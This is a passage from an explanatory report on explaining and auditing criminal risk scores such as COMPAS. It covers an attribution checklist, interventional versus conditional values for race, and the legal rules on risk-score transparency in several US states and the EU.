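| 7 | Approximation error, sample sizes and random seeds | No sampling, since both calculations are exact |
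| 8 | A sanity check | Retrain the rule on shuffled re-arrest labels and see whether the attributions change |
| 9 | A measure of faithfulness to the model and one of stability | Compare the attributions with actual changes in output, and repeat for similar defendants |
| 10 | Known problems that are likely to apply | Race is associated with age and priors |

Sarpong and Commey's four steps for investigating a disagreement would quickly resolve this one. The consultants explained the same output with the same features, and both calculations are exact, but they differ on item 4, the treatment of missing features. By Sarpong and Commey's standard, the consultants therefore answered different questions and do not substantively disagree.

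For tabular data like this, Sarpong and Commey recommend using interventional values by default for tree-based models, and discussing conditional values where the correlation between features is structural and meaningful. An auditor who followed only the default would report a value of zero for race in any model that doesn't use race as an input. An audit about race should therefore give both interventional and conditional values or, better, the group rates behind them.

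The checklist covers only the attributions in a fairness audit. A consultant could complete all ten items without reporting a false positive rate, training a second model or asking whether the prior-offence count measures offending. Sarpong and Commey present it as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

### Legal duties to explain or audit a score

In Wisconsin, the *Loomis* ruling requires presentence reports to warn judges about COMPAS, but it does not require anyone to explain a defendant's score. The court said the warnings should change as new evidence appears. Its opinion also lists laws that, as of 2016, directed judges in states such as Kentucky and Washington to consider risk assessments. As the court describes them, those laws concern the use of the tools and give defendants no right to see the calculation.

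Idaho went further in 2019 with a law on pretrial risk assessment tools, section 19-1910 of the Idaho Code. It opens the records used to build and validate a tool to public inspection and lets defendants review the calculations behind their own scores. It also stops developers from using trade secrecy to block disclosure in court. A law like this would have given Loomis and Rodríguez much of the access they lacked, but Idaho's covers decisions before trial, not sentencing or parole.

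New York's parole board must consider the COMPAS assessment. The New York State Board of Parole's *Administrative Appeal Decision* (2021) overturned a refusal of parole to another prisoner, Adolfo Rodriguez. The recorded ground of appeal was that the board had not considered COMPAS or had departed from it. This ground concerns the board's use of a score rather than how the software produces it. According to Fordham Law's notice of a *Times Union* commentary (2023), the law professor Martha Rayner was still criticising the lack of transparency around the parole version of COMPAS.

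Louisiana gives risk scores more power than Wisconsin allows. ProPublica's *An algorithm deemed this nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner a "moderate risk"* (2025) reports that a state law bars thousands of prisoners from early release because of a score from a tool other than COMPAS. One of them, Calvin Alexander, had a clean disciplinary record and had taken the classes the parole board asked for. According to ProPublica, the algorithm focuses on factors prisoners cannot change, so an accurate explanation of the score would show someone in Alexander's position why he was ineligible but give him no way to become eligible.

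The European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk many tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess a person's risk of reoffending. The Act sets duties on documentation, data quality and human oversight for high-risk systems, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The Act does not govern how American courts and parole boards use COMPAS.
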